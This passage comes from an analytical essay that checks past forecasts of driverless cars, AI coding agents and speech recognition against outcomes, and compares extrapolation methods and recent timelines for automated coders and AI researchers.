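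Some sceptics then proved too pessimistic. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo now offers passengers such a service in 14 cities, although remote staff still help its cars.

When Argo closed in October 2022, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, thought profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. Waymo has since grown quickly, but its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish Waymo's profit or loss, so Farley may still be right about profitability. Forecasts of driverless cars everywhere by 2020 were wrong, and so were predictions, based on the missed dates, that they would not work anywhere for decades.

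### Forecasts for software

The best-known forecast for software is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. By November, the best score had reached only about 81%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the AI 2027 scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. In November their group reported, based on an investigation by METR, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. The grades differ mainly because they measure different things, and research inside one company can run ahead of a scenario while benchmarks and company revenue lag behind it.

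Naam judges *AI 2027* by another measure, the length of task that agents complete on real work inside AI companies, and finds that the scenario overestimated it by a factor of more than 100. He adds that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is two and a half years. But he also found that the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

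Forecasters have also been too cautious about software. Cotra's post on the twelve-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

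Forecasts of how much AI would help working programmers, by contrast, have been too optimistic. Before METR's first trial with open-source developers, economists forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning researchers forecast 38%. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. The experts had presumably seen how well models did on benchmarks, but those scores were a poor guide to how AI would affect experienced people working on code they knew.

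### Three ways to forecast a gap

Companies and experts often don't explain how they arrive at the dates they forecast. Grace and colleagues mention a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. This section therefore checks how three explicit methods would have done.

In early 2025 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, and Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of 207 days. Extending this trend by a year gives 3.4 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Growth was rapid, as the trend implied, but the extrapolated figure was too low by a factor of about 3.5 after one year.

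For speech, the error rate on Switchboard halved every 6.5 years on average up to 2017, when it was 5.1%. Another five years at that rate would have brought it to 3.0%. In 2022, Faria and colleagues reported 4.39% for an IBM system against the official transcripts and 2.72% against their corrected ones. The forecast was therefore too optimistic by the official transcripts and slightly too cautious by the corrected ones. A forecaster could not have used either this trend or the one for software to predict how the machines would do on overlapping voices or unfamiliar code.

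**Using the delay in a similar field.** Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses the personal computer as a comparison. About 20 years passed between when computers became invaluable for most jobs and when most jobs used them. Someone who applied that delay to coding agents in early 2025 would have expected them to become standard in the mid-2040s. But by May 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic and at the company studied by He and colleagues.

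The same delay looks more sensible for driving. Counting 20 years from Waymo's first public driverless rides in October 2020 gives 2040. In February 2026, Waymo drove about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the US. To reach half of all miles by 2040, driverless mileage would have to double about every 13 or 14 months. Waymo's total mileage has recently doubled about every seven and a half months, so the forecast could still prove right. That growth will be harder to sustain once Waymo has met demand in the easiest cities, and its cars currently can't use freeways.

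Forecasts of how quickly AI will be adopted depend largely on which field they use for comparison. A company can adopt a coding agent by buying a subscription, but a driverless taxi service needs cars, depots and permission in each new place. Astral Codex Ten allows for this uncertainty, giving a 25% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work within three years of becoming able to do 90% of such jobs, and a 50% chance within ten years.

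A forecast based on the reliability required would have predicted Waymo's success too late. In 2022 a forecaster might have noted that people drive 265,000 miles between injury crashes, while Waymo's test cars went 17,000 miles between disengagements. By that comparison, Waymo was about four doublings short of human reliability, and at the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's system, it would have caught up in 2029. Its cars already had far fewer injury crashes than people by January 2025.

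The disengagement-based forecast fails because most disengagements would not have led to a crash. It would also have ranked Cruise well ahead of Waymo. Crash rates are the right measure, but good crash data became available only after the cars had driven millions of miles without a human driver, when there was much less left to forecast.

Reliability did better as a guide to software. With the invented costs used earlier, delegating a two-hour repair of an internal tool to a model is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 47% of the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, succeeded on about half of tasks that long. Developers at He's company greatly increased their output with AI over the following year. The close match is partly luck, since different costs would give a different date. But the method would also have correctly predicted that companies would delegate cheap, easily checked repairs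 long before they let a car drive alone.

### Current forecasts for software

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

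| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought both dates well forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

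Their favourite method no longer relies on METR's time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. If U₀ is today's speed-up, U₁ the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder and D the doubling time of the part above 1, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2\left(\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo assumes that engineers already work twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. These assumptions put the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.2 times, near the upper end of METR's estimates from its second trial, the date would move to spring 2029. If today's speed-up were twofold but the gain doubled every ten months, the date would move to early 2030. The doubling time matters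 more than today's speed-up, and the five-month figure comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts even earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. AI researchers meet this standard if a company would rather rely entirely on them than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is more demanding than the standard for an automated coder, so the group's August forecasts for coding are probably out of date.

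The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. The group's own model had done badly on this question. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam points out that METR had to redact some of its strongest evidence at Anthropic's request. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If the economists are right, progress could slow when spending does, and the dates in forecasts that assume AI will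 keep accelerating its own development would be too early.

### Current forecasts for driving and speech

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about the effects of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. That requires the share to double about once a year, which is slower than Waymo's recent growth. Ride-hailing is also a small part of all driving, so even if the forecast is right, humans would still drive nearly all miles in America.

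*Introducing LEAP* had to correct its wording of a question about rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert on the panel expected 23% of its members to say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. This figure is a prediction of other experts' future opinions, not the probability that the scenario will happen.

In October 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would offer a million trips a week by the end of 2026. It was providing a little over 600,000 in September. If trips grow as fast as mileage has recently, Waymo will reach a million in early 2027, and the loss of freeway service could delay that further.

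In the religious-radio study, the speech recogniser Whisper Large v3 Turbo had twice the error rate of careful transcribers. If errors keep halving every 6.5 years, a successor would match those transcribers around 2031. Newer recognisers may already be closer, but the study tested only Whisper. The estimate applies to clear American broadcasts, not to crowded rooms or languages with few recordings.
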